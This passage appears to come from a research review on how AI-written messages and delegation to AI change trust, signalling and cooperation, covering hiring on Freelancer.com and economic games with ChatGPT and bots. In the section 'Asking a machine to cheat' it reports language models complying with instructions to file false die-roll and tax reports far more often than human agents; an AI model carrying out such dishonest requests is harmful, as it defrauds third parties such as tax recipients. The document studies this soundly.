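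These partners were at the stage in the example of Mara's letter where a message takes 0.2 in effort and still earns 3, so they got full credit for friendliness that took one tap. That is pleasant for everyone in a seven-minute chat between strangers, but it depends on the reader not knowing that AI suggested the words. The suggestions also served only the person typing, and suggestions that take account of both people might work differently.

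### Application letters before and after ChatGPT

Hiring shows how readers respond to AI-written messages once they have had time to adjust. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short letter. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin explains that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

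*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade cover letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood its goal. Tailoring to the job counted double, and a letter nearly identical to the worker's other letters got no marks for tailoring. The platform also recorded how long each worker took to apply after opening the post.

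Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers spent an average of a minute and a half on an application letter. Even that little effort was informative, because the same worker wrote a better-tailored letter when she took longer, and hired workers who had taken longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Improving a letter by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her asking price by $25.67, when the average asking price was about $149.

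By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85, a fall of 42%. Better letters no longer predicted five-star work. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher.

The letters' scores were more spread out than before, unlike in the example with Mara, where the letters all become alike. Employers could presumably still tell a good letter from a bad one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference. The letters kept some value, since employers still behaved as if a better one were worth about $15.

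A before-and-after comparison can also pick up other changes, such as the rise in the average number of applications per job from 29 in the earlier period to 63 in the later one. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, look at a narrower period, the months around April 2023, when Freelancer.com launched its AI letter-writer without warning. They measured tailoring by the overlap in wording between letter and job post, across more than five million applications for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, starting in the first month. GPT-4 had come out a month before the launch, so the platform's tool may not explain the whole change, but the ease of writing with AI is the most plausible cause.

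Employers couldn't see who had used the tool. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with it and by 36% for letters written without it, though some of the latter may have been written with ChatGPT. Still, people who wrote their own letters seem to have received less credit because others had stopped writing theirs, as happens to the committed writer in the example.

### Whether employers hire worse workers

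Galdin and Silbert's figures on whether less able people got the jobs come from a simulation, not from these measurements. They fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT. In the model, workers differ in ability and in their cost of doing the job, and they choose a price and how much effort to put into the letter. The researchers then removed the letters and let workers compete on price and on visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

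In the simulated market, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Able workers lost out because they tended to have higher costs and couldn't win jobs by charging less. Employers as a group were hardly affected, since they hired less able workers but paid them less.

The simulation is more extreme than what the researchers observed. It makes letters worthless, whereas their measured value fell by less than half, and it gives employers no new way to identify good applicants. Cui and colleagues found that the share of jobs filled, the share completed, and pay did not change in the first months after the AI tool arrived. This is mildly reassuring but doesn't refute the simulation, because they did not measure the ability of the people hired, and the simulation predicts only a 1.5% drop in hiring.

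*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) tested readers' judgments of expertise against writers' actual experience. In the experiment, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. They wrote each one first unaided and then with ChatGPT available. Another 801 people with relevant experience in hiring or investing judged which writers were experts, knowing which pitches had involved ChatGPT. Their errors were 4–9% larger when writers could use ChatGPT. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the collapse in the example.

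### When AI makes a letter more informative

The example assumes that AI helps everyone down to the same cost. Cowgill and colleagues built a model without that assumption. The quality of a letter is the sum of the writer's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI, and chance. Everyone makes the same effort in the model, so what matters is whether experts or non-experts get the bigger boost, which the covariance between expertise and boost measures. The reader's average squared error in guessing expertise is

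(1 − ρ²) × the variance of expertise,

where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the letter. If expertise, boost and chance each have a variance of 1, the errors work out as follows:

| Situation | Covariance | Reader's error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.50 |
| AI boost unrelated to expertise | 0 | 0.67 |
| AI helps non-experts more | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| AI helps experts more | 0.5 | 0.44 |

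These illustrative numbers show that AI can make letters more informative if it helps experts sufficiently more than non-experts. In the experiment as a whole, non-experts seemed to gain slightly more, although the difference could be due to chance. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately when the writers could use ChatGPT.

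Cowgill and colleagues suggest this is because someone who has worked in education for years knows the names of the software and can guide the AI's draft, even in shaky English, while a newcomer with the same English can do neither. If that's right, these experts' knowledge was hidden when they wrote without AI. But the experiments date from 2023, and newer models need less guidance, so the experts' advantage may have changed.

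AI improves weaker writers' cover letters, but it's less clear that it helps them get jobs. Cui and colleagues found that an AI tool on Freelancer.com improved tailoring most for workers who had previously tailored their letters least. Access seemed to raise a worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, but they don't consider that result robust. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which weaker applicants' cover letters also improved the most. These applicants got no more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters.

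The benefits may be easier to get in private life, where the writer isn't one of 60 applicants. In the interviews reported in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half the participants thought AI had helped them manage their relationships, for instance by helping them express themselves. One had previously struggled to pick up on hints. Those who found AI helpful tended to use it less over time, perhaps because they had learned from it. The other half noticed little or no effect on their relationships.

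Galdin and Silbert distinguish between writing to persuade and writing to inform. AI damages persuasive writing as a signal, because everyone who wants to persuade has a reason to look as good as possible. It can improve informative writing, as when a worker explains which kinds of jobs she wants. Many messages do both. An apology can explain how the ladder broke, which AI may help a tongue-tied man do, but it is also meant to show that he is sorry.

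### What readers turn to instead

Readers who can't rely on a letter look for evidence that is harder to fake. On Freelancer.com, they turned to work history. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply grew 22% stronger after the AI tool arrived. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators' demand for evidence that was harder to produce rose by about 6–9% when writers could use ChatGPT. This evidence was third-party background verification for job applicants and market research for business ideas.

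A record of past work is the kind of reputation that indirect reciprocity depends on, and for workers who have one, it may be a better guide than a letter was. But 84% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's later sample had never won a job on the platform. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the letter, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. If so, employers who switch from letters to ratings will favour established workers without learning much about workers' ability.

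An employer can assess newcomers by talking to them, or by hiring several briefly and keeping the best, as Galdin and Silbert propose. Both methods take far more time than reading a letter, so an employer with 60 applicants can use them for only a few.

Another possibility is to make unaided writing recognisable again. *Labor market signals* reports that recruiters who learned about AI use placed more value on good letters written by people. In the example, a committed writer who could prove that he wrote the apology himself would get 3 and give up 1, which is better than the 1.3 he gets when nobody can tell. A voluntary label won't provide that proof, because Khadpe and colleagues' results imply that anyone who sends an AI-written apology has a good reason to leave the label off.

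Readers may still notice some of the editing that people do to AI drafts. Workers on Freelancer.com submitted more than three-quarters of their AI-written letters within a minute of generating them. Cui and colleagues found that when the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, their chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. Workers may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best, so the editing may not have caused the increase.

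Someone who breaks a neighbour's ladder can come round and mend it instead of making a personal apology, and AI doesn't make the repair any easier. People who know each other only through messages don't have this option.

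## Letting AI decide in games of trust and cooperation

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that affects other people, such as how much to offer a supplier or whether to trust a stranger with money. It goes further than sending an AI-written apology, where the sender still decides to apologise. Automatic steering lets people delegate a narrow set of decisions, while language models let them delegate almost any choice they can put into words. The other person then has to decide how to treat someone who has delegated the choice.

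### Five games against ChatGPT

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied this with 3,552 people, of whom 2,905 played five standard games with a partner:

- **Ultimatum game:** one player offers the other a share of 10 points, and both get nothing if the other refuses.
- **Trust game:** a sender can hand over 2 points, which the experimenters triple to 6, and the receiver decides how many to return.
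- **Prisoner's dilemma:** both players get 5 if they cooperate and 3 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and the partner gets 8.
- **Stag hunt:** both get 8 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and the partner gets 5.
- **Coordination game:** each picks one of five planets, and both get 5 if they match and 2 if they don't.

One player in each pair had AI support. In some groups, ChatGPT randomly took over that player's decision half the time. In others, the player chose whether to delegate. The partner could respond differently to a person and to ChatGPT, except in the groups where delegation was secret.

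ChatGPT's earnings went to the person it was playing for, so anyone who was stingy towards ChatGPT left that person with less money. This separates the experiment from studies of bots that play for themselves. In those studies, researchers have repeatedly found that people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, which *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* calls the machine penalty.

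People were stingier all the same. These are the average decisions in the groups where the partner knew who was deciding:

| Decision | Towards a person | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Sent points in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Points returned (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
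| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

Most of these effects are modest. Dvorak and colleagues combined the seven decisions into one index, which is higher when people make choices that tend to raise payoffs. When ChatGPT took over at random, the index was 0.69 for decisions towards a person and 0.65 for decisions towards ChatGPT, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. When the other player had chosen to delegate, the index was 0.71 towards a person and 0.63 towards ChatGPT, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.

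Participants were about as generous to people who had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT as to people whose decisions it had taken over by chance. This direct comparison doesn't support reading the larger gap as a penalty for choosing to delegate. Letting people personalise ChatGPT with seven questions about their character also made no difference to how partners treated them.

Participants said afterwards that they considered AI less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and that they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other player. Their distrust was partly misplaced. ChatGPT, in an early version from January 2023, always cooperated in the stag hunt. If p is the chance that your partner cooperates, cooperating earns you 8p + (1 − p) points on average and refusing earns you 5p + 4(1 − p), so cooperating is better whenever p is above one half. With ChatGPT, p was 1, so the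 30% who refused got 5 points instead of 8 and left the person behind ChatGPT with 1 instead of 8. Distrust made more sense in the trust game, where ChatGPT often sent points but returned few. Participants saw none of ChatGPT's choices, so they had no way to know in which game distrust made more sense.

*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, estimated that average earnings would fall by 6% if both players treated each other the way they treated ChatGPT. That estimate covers only the human reactions. The published version also counts ChatGPT's own decisions, which were generous enough to raise average earnings in most of the games. The clear exception was the coordination game, where ChatGPT rarely picked the popular planet. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the gain went largely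 to the partner without AI support.

### Secret delegation and disclosure rules

Participants delegated 38% of their decisions to AI when their partner would know about it and 41% when their partner would not. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that some people expected worse treatment if they delegated openly. Participants delegated the decision whether to trust someone more than half the time, and the stag hunt decision only about a quarter of the time. Those who delegated also didn't have to write a short justification, so some may have delegated to avoid the work.

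Partners who couldn't tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved much as they did towards a person, with an index of 0.71, even though they expected others to delegate often. They would also have struggled to recognise ChatGPT from its decisions. When 647 independent raters saw pairs of decisions, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, they did better than guessing only in the prisoner's dilemma. Written justifications made ChatGPT identifiable in every game except the coordination game, because its explanations were more technical than people's.

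This complicates the case for rules that require people to disclose delegation. If 38% of people delegate and everyone knows who they are, delegators face an index of 0.63 and everyone else faces 0.71, an average of about 0.68. If nobody knows who delegates, everyone faces 0.71. On these figures, disclosure leaves delegators worse off and doesn't help anyone else. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency rules, such as the EU AI Act's rules for AI-generated content, need support from measures that build trust, like independent testing of the systems.

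Secrecy is not necessarily better. The games were single encounters without feedback, and people who later discover they have been dealing with ChatGPT may stop giving strangers the benefit of the doubt. Secrecy also makes reputations less reliable, because partners will credit people with generosity that may be ChatGPT's.

The effect of disclosure also depends on what is disclosed. A partner who is told only that an AI made the decision can rely only on a general suspicion of machines. In the stag hunt, adding that the AI always cooperates would give even a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same information could encourage defection, because a selfish partner who is sure the other will cooperate earns 8 by defecting and only 5 by cooperating.

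### Knowing that others may use AI

Dvorak and colleagues found that uncertainty about AI did no harm, but Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, found that it did. In April 2026, they ran two games with 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool, in groups of four. The main comparison involves 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. About half knew that the ban covered their whole group, while the others knew that some members might be using AI to help them decide.

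The first game was a public goods game with four players, who each had 20 tokens. Each token a player put into a common pot paid 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. The contributor therefore lost 0.6 on each token, while the group gained 0.6. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each player would end up with 32, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

In the second game, the weakest-link game, each player divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. Every player earned 1.6 for each hour the lowest contributor put into the joint project, so any hours others contributed beyond that were wasted. Players gained nothing by contributing less than the rest of the group, but contributing a lot was risky if they doubted that everyone else would too.

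| | AI banned for everyone | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens given | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Hours given | 12.62 | 10.40 |

These are falls of 22% and 18%. (The paper reports 29% and 21%, which is how much higher the first column is than the second.) The fall in hours surprised the researchers. They had expected AI advice to make participants think others were more likely to realize that everyone does best if they all give the full 20 hours.

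In the public goods game, people did not expect their group to give measurably less if some members might use AI. But their estimate of what others considered an appropriate contribution fell from 8.64 tokens to 6.61, and they felt less close to members who might use AI. Most people were willing to give more if others gave more, whether or not their partners might use AI, but those whose partners might use AI raised their contributions less for each extra token the others gave.

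Whether the suspicion was justified depends on the AI, so a player who knows only that somebody may be using one can't predict much. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the public goods game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving everything 54 times and nothing 43 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT mostly recommended no hours and Gemini almost always recommended all 20.

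Resentment over unequal access may partly explain why uncertainty mattered in Bonn and not in the earlier experiment, but it is not a complete explanation. Dvorak and colleagues gave every participant a turn with AI support, while the people in Bonn were under a ban that did not apply to others. But in an experiment that Atella-Suri and Kube summarise, Shen and colleagues also gave AI help to only one side in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma. Overall cooperation did not change significantly, though people without AI saw those with it as more competitive and less warm.

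Attitudes to AI may also have changed between the two experiments, or the Bonn result may be partly due to chance. It comes from about 80 people in each group, and the evidence for both differences is fairly weak (P = 0.042 and P = 0.031). If the result holds up, keeping quiet about AI will not protect cooperation, because people give less when others merely might be using it. A believable assurance that nobody is using AI would then be valuable.

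### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can also change what people want done on their behalf. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a common measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

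In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". Some chose among three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, one honest, one that sometimes cheated and one that always reported six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study with 801 people made delegation optional and found almost the same rates of honesty:

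| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By the participant | about 95% |
| By a program following written rules | about 75% |
| By a program trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a program with a goal set on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. The lie is hard to ignore when people give a program a rule such as "if the die roll is 1, report 6". They can avoid spelling out a lie by turning a dial towards profit and leaving the program to work out how to cheat.

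The 15% figure may exaggerate how many people wanted serious cheating, because only one of the seven positions on the dial counted as honest. Someone who moved it a single notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The interfaces do seem to matter, since the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reports instead. Participants may also have taken a setting called "maximize profit" as permission to use it.

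Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than human agents. In a second task, participants declared their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare slightly less of the income (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%).

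The agents differed much more. When instructed to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Explicitly forbidding false reports at the end of the user's instructions was the most effective safeguard, while a general reminder about honesty did much less for most of the models. All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. But a human assistant's conscience is an obstacle to cheating, and delegating to any software removes that obstacle unless its developers build one in.

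### Whether delegators are punished less

People have another reason to delegate to a machine if onlookers blame it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reported early evidence that onlookers might do so. In a German laboratory, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether to rely on their own answers or an agent's. For some, the agent was another participant. For others, it was an algorithm programmed to be about as accurate as the people in the room. One randomly chosen answer decided whether a third person received a bonus. That person could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points.

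When the answer was wrong, people who had relied on the algorithm received an average tip of 12.96 points, compared with 8.53 for people who had used their own work. Relying on another person brought no such advantage over one's own work (8.26 against 7.29). The evidence for a machine advantage is thin, because the first difference is only just significant and Feier and colleagues did not test whether it was larger than the second. Participants also did not seem to exploit the larger tips. They delegated 56% of the time to the algorithm and 46% of the time to a person, a difference that could be chance.

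A person who takes AI advice gives up less control than one who delegates, because they still make the final choice. Atella-Suri and Kube cite work by Leib and colleagues showing that such advice can affect ethically relevant behaviour. When it does, an onlooker may find it hard to tell how much the choice was the person's own.

A more recent experiment found harshness rather than leniency towards AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would pay to act on their disapproval of AI users. The targets had counted emojis in five pictures, some with access to a language model's answers, and had each earned a £1 bonus for getting all five right. Another 491 people in the UK each had 40 pence, which they could spend on destroying those bonuses with no gain to themselves. Each penny spent destroyed 5 pence.

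On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of people who had not used the model, and 36% of the bonus of people who had used it for every picture. The more often someone had used it, the more they lost. Participants who frequently used language models punished heavy use less severely than other participants did.

This can only loosely be called the kind of third-party punishment that sustains cooperation, because the targets had permission to use the model and had harmed nobody. The averages also obscure how restrained many participants were, since half destroyed 20% or less of the heaviest users' bonuses. Judging 13 cases in a row may have led participants to draw distinctions between them, although the same pattern appeared in the first set of cases alone.

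Niszczota and Grützner suggest that people resent a reward without effort, which may help to explain why their results conflict with those of Feier and colleagues. The emoji counters who delegated did less work and kept the money themselves. In the German experiment, the bonus went to somebody else, and using an algorithm could be a sensible way to help that person. The leniency in that experiment also followed failures, whereas the people who lost their bonuses in the emoji experiment had all succeeded. That difference alone doesn't explain the conflict, since Feier and colleagues found that people who succeeded with a machine were not rewarded less. It seems more likely that onlookers care about whom the delegation was meant to benefit, but neither experiment varied this directly.

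The emoji experiment also shows how weak voluntary disclosure can be. Some targets reported their own use of the model, and participants knew they had only the target's word for it. People who said they had used no AI lost 11.5% of their bonus, slightly more than the 9.7% lost by people whose abstinence was visible. People who admitted using the model for all five pictures lost 32%, so a disclosure rule that relies on people's word gives heavy users a good reason to lie. The assurance that might have helped in Bonn would therefore be hard to believe without some way to check it.

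### Deciding in advance

Other evidence suggests that delegation can make people less selfish. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, an earlier study led by Celso de Melo, people who programmed self-driving cars cooperated more than people at the wheel. The researchers attributed this to the short-term rewards of selfishness being less noticeable when programming. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes the experiments as computerised, so nobody was on a real road. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the effect also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars. It also includes the researchers' caution that manufacturers and governments may make some of these choices in practice.

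In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 460 people in groups of four. Each player started with 40 points and could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached 80 points, players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 50% chance of losing it. If all four contributed equally to reach the target, each would keep 20 points for certain. If nobody contributed, each would also keep 20 points on average.

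In some groups, people played for themselves. In the others, each person programmed a delegate before the game by filling in a table of how much it should give, depending on what the rest of the group had given in the previous round. People could include a second strategy for later in the game, but could not step in once the game had begun.

When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 points a round, groups with delegates contributed more, averaging 92 points in the first game, well over the target. When players could also give 1 or 3 points, delegation did not significantly change the total but made groups less likely to reach the target. Across both versions, 42 of the 71 groups with delegates reached the target in the first game, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves. People who played live could adjust as the fund grew, whereas delegates often overshot or fell just short.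 An earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, reported more favourable results for delegation, but it used groups of six and a 90% risk of loss.

In a surprise second game with the same partners, people whose delegates had failed raised their contributions. Groups that had played for themselves and failed tended to give little the second time, though there were only seven such groups. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who decide in advance are calmer and don't react angrily to each stingy move, or that they attribute low contributions to programming mistakes.

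Deciding in advance can't fully explain why these delegates were cooperative and the die-roll programs were not, because Köbis and colleagues' participants also gave their instructions in advance. Those who wrote rules had to specify every response, much like the people who filled in Terrucha and colleagues' table, yet they were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves.

A more plausible explanation is that planning ahead helps when the main threat to cooperation is provocation. In a ten-round game, one selfish move can set off a chain of retaliation, and people who plan their moves beforehand are less likely to start one. Nobody is provoked by a die roll, so planning has no retaliation to prevent, and writing the rules shows participants the profit from every possible lie at once. This explanation would also fit Shirado and colleagues' finding that automatic steering ended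 turn-taking, since those drivers left the swerve to the car and were not planning a response to anyone.

Testing this account would require a group of participants who write binding plans that a person then carries out. In Terrucha and colleagues' experiment, everyone who decided in advance also used a machine, so we can't separate the effect of deciding in advance from the effect of using a machine.

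Most people still built reciprocity into their plans. Only 32 of the 284 people with delegates programmed an opening strategy that gave the same amount whatever the others did. Between the two games, they could see how the other members had programmed their delegates. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to forgive a low contributor whose program shows that he would have given more if others had. Onlookers can make that judgment from a table of planned contributions, but they would have to guess what someone wanted from a dial set halfway towards profit.

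## Bots in networks where people help those who helped others

A bot can give and receive help like any other member of a group, rather than making choices for someone who keeps the earnings. Suppose Mara frees a delivery robot stuck in the snow. Her neighbours may think as well of her as if she had helped a person, or they may feel that it doesn't count. If they feel it doesn't count, indirect reciprocity gives her no reason to help the robot.

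### Giving around a ring

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, tested how bots affect people's tendency to help those who helped others in two online experiments with people in the United States. In the first, 2,192 people played in rings of four. In each round, every member had 10 tokens and could send any number to the next member, and each token doubled in value when sent. Nobody could repay a gift directly, but members saw how much the next member had just sent to someone else before deciding, so they could reward generosity. The member behind them would see how much they had sent in turn.

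Every ring contained two people and two bots. Each bot sent the next member as many tokens as that member had sent. In about half the rings, the researchers told participants which members were bots. In the others, they said that all four members were people, and explained the deception afterwards. The deception let them vary what participants knew while keeping the bots' behaviour the same.

People who knew about the bots sent 0.54 fewer tokens per round. The reduction came from people giving to a bot. In the same rings, people giving to another person sent about as much as those who believed the whole ring was human, once the researchers adjusted for how generous the recipient had been. Whether the member who would give to them was a bot made no measurable difference.

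Participants who knew about the bots said they cared about their reputation as much as the others did, but they thought bots deserved help less. Accounting for this opinion reduced the estimated drop in giving to known bots from 0.73 tokens to 0.38, so this opinion may explain about half of the effect.

Lower giving can also spread around a ring. For every token less a member had sent, the person behind them sent that member 0.38 tokens less, while a bot in the same position sent a full token less. The bots therefore cut their giving more than people did in response to stinginess, including stinginess towards other bots.

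### Credit for helping a bot

In the second experiment, which involved no deception, 1,985 participants each made 16 separate decisions about whether to keep a token or give it away, which doubled its value. Some decisions were private, while in others a third player would see the choice and could then help the participant or refuse. Being observed made participants more willing to help both bots and people, although they still helped people much more often than bots.

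In half of the decisions, participants learned whether another player had helped or refused someone, and then decided whether to help that player. These are the shares who helped:

| What the other player had done | The player was a person | The player was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a person | 68% | 43% |
| Helped a bot | 63% | 43% |
| Refused a bot | 22% | 11% |
| Refused a person | 16% | 12% |

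In the middle column, the tokens always went to a person who had earlier helped or refused a bot. The column therefore measures whether people treat someone differently depending on how that person treated a bot. The low figures for bots could simply mean that people saw no point in giving tokens to a program, but that can't explain the differences in the middle column.

Whether the recipient was a bot or a person only slightly affected someone's own chance of being helped. Helping a bot rather than a person reduced that chance by 5 percentage points, and refusing a bot rather than a person increased it by 6. Whether someone had helped at all mattered far more. Observers took the recipient into account, which they would not do under image scoring, but they did not treat bots like people with bad reputations, whom others can refuse without harming their own reputation.

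Small differences can still matter when the return on helping is close to its cost. Helping a person costs 1 token and raises the helper's chance of being helped by an observer from 16% to 68%. That help is worth 2 tokens, so the 52-point increase is worth 1.04 tokens on average. Helping a bot raises the chance from 22% to 63%, which is worth 0.82 tokens, so on these figures only helping a person recovers the 1-token cost. If help were worth 3 tokens instead of 2, helping either would return more than it cost, and the difference would hardly matter.

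The bots in both experiments appeared only as a picture of a robot with a letter for a name, and participants could not choose their partners. Harrell and Traeger suggest that in larger networks, where people can choose, they might avoid bots and build their reputations by helping only other people.

### Uncertainty about the norm

Earlier work found larger differences in a game with punishment. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 7,917 people. In the main game, a helper could split their money equally with a player who had none. A punisher could give up a quarter of their own money to take away half the money of a helper who refused. A trustor then saw what the helper or the punisher had done and decided how much money to send them in a trust game.

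Helpers shared with a person 86% of the time and with a bot 59% of the time. They were penalized less for refusing a bot. Punishers acted against 48% of helpers who refused a person but only 27% of those who refused a bot, and trustors sent 14% of their money to helpers who had refused a person and 27% to those who had refused a bot. Sharing with a bot earned helpers nearly as much trust as sharing with a person. Trustors sent 68% of their money to helpers who had shared with a person and 63% to those who had shared with a bot, a difference that could be chance.

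Punishers also gained less trust from defending a bot. Punishing someone who had refused a person raised onlookers' trust in the punisher by 21 percentage points, compared with 5 points for punishing someone who had refused a bot. That trust is one of the few benefits a bystander can get from punishing.

Makovi and colleagues attribute these differences partly to uncertainty about what other people consider right. Trustors who believed that more people approved of sharing also rewarded it more, and participants generally underestimated how many people approved. The researchers then told trustors about this approval. In one study, the message increased the trust that bots gained by sharing with people, from 44 to 55 points, but had no clear effect on the trust that people gained by sharing with bots. In another, it increased the trust that people gained, from 37 to 46 points, but had no clear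 effect on the trust that bots gained. The analyses also left out people who did not believe the message, and they may have been the least inclined to trust such helpers. The results are therefore only weak evidence that telling people about a norm helps.

### Rewards and punishments together

*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's own rewards and punishments could remove the machine penalty. Nearly 2,000 people, in groups of four, played 20 rounds of a public goods game with the same rate of return as the one in Bonn. All the players were people, but the researchers told participants in some groups that their three partners were machines. Any difference in contributions therefore came from participants' beliefs about their partners, not from how machines play.

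| What players could do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward or punish players | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each increased contributions, but only using both together closed the gap. When only rewards were available, people who thought they were playing with machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if to test whether the rewards would continue. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible, even though players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish.

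The researchers had not predicted this pattern and present their explanation as exploratory. Compared with either tool alone, the combination raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who thought their partners were machines and lowered them by 1 token among people who knew their partners were human. The decrease could be due to chance, but it helped close the gap, so the gap's closing overstates how much cooperation with supposed machines improved.

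### Experiments that found no gap

In the same experiment, people who believed that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as people in groups they knew to be human. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied this kind of mixed group more closely by having 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each group had three people and one bot, which they described to some groups as a person and to others as an AI. Each player had 100 tokens a round and saw only the group's total contribution. Average contributions under the two labels differed by 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. People's views about how much they ought to contribute were also nearly the same.

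This is good evidence that one AI in a group need not disturb cooperation, but people seemed to respond little to how much the fourth player gave, so it is not surprising that they also ignored its label. The bot gave all 100 of its tokens in some groups, none in others, and the group's previous average in the rest, and these strategies made no clear difference to what people gave. The analysis also doesn't account for members of the same group influencing one another, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the test indicates.

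Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups where nobody can see who gave what. Reputation can't work in such groups anyway.

Other experiments found no gap even when people knew which partners were machines. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 students in China played ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and after a short exchange of messages. Some played with GPT-4 agents instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. Fair agents considered both players' interests but gave slightly more weight to their own. When students knew they were playing with machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with cooperative agents, which consistently cooperated.

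Although the rates were similar, students agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with one another, and then broke those agreements more often. Fair agents occasionally broke agreements too, and students cooperated most with agents that sometimes did so. The agents also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that breaking agreements increased cooperation. A simpler possible explanation is that students saw an agent that always cooperated as safe to exploit.

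*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied longer relationships in a laboratory experiment. In it, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with it, 84% when they could chat once at the start, and 85% when they could chat before every round. With chat before every round, people paired with each other cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people paired with the AI, although this difference faded in later games.

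So there was no machine penalty when people could talk to the AI. But the experiment had no group in which people played each other without chatting, so we don't know whether talking removed a penalty or there was none to begin with.

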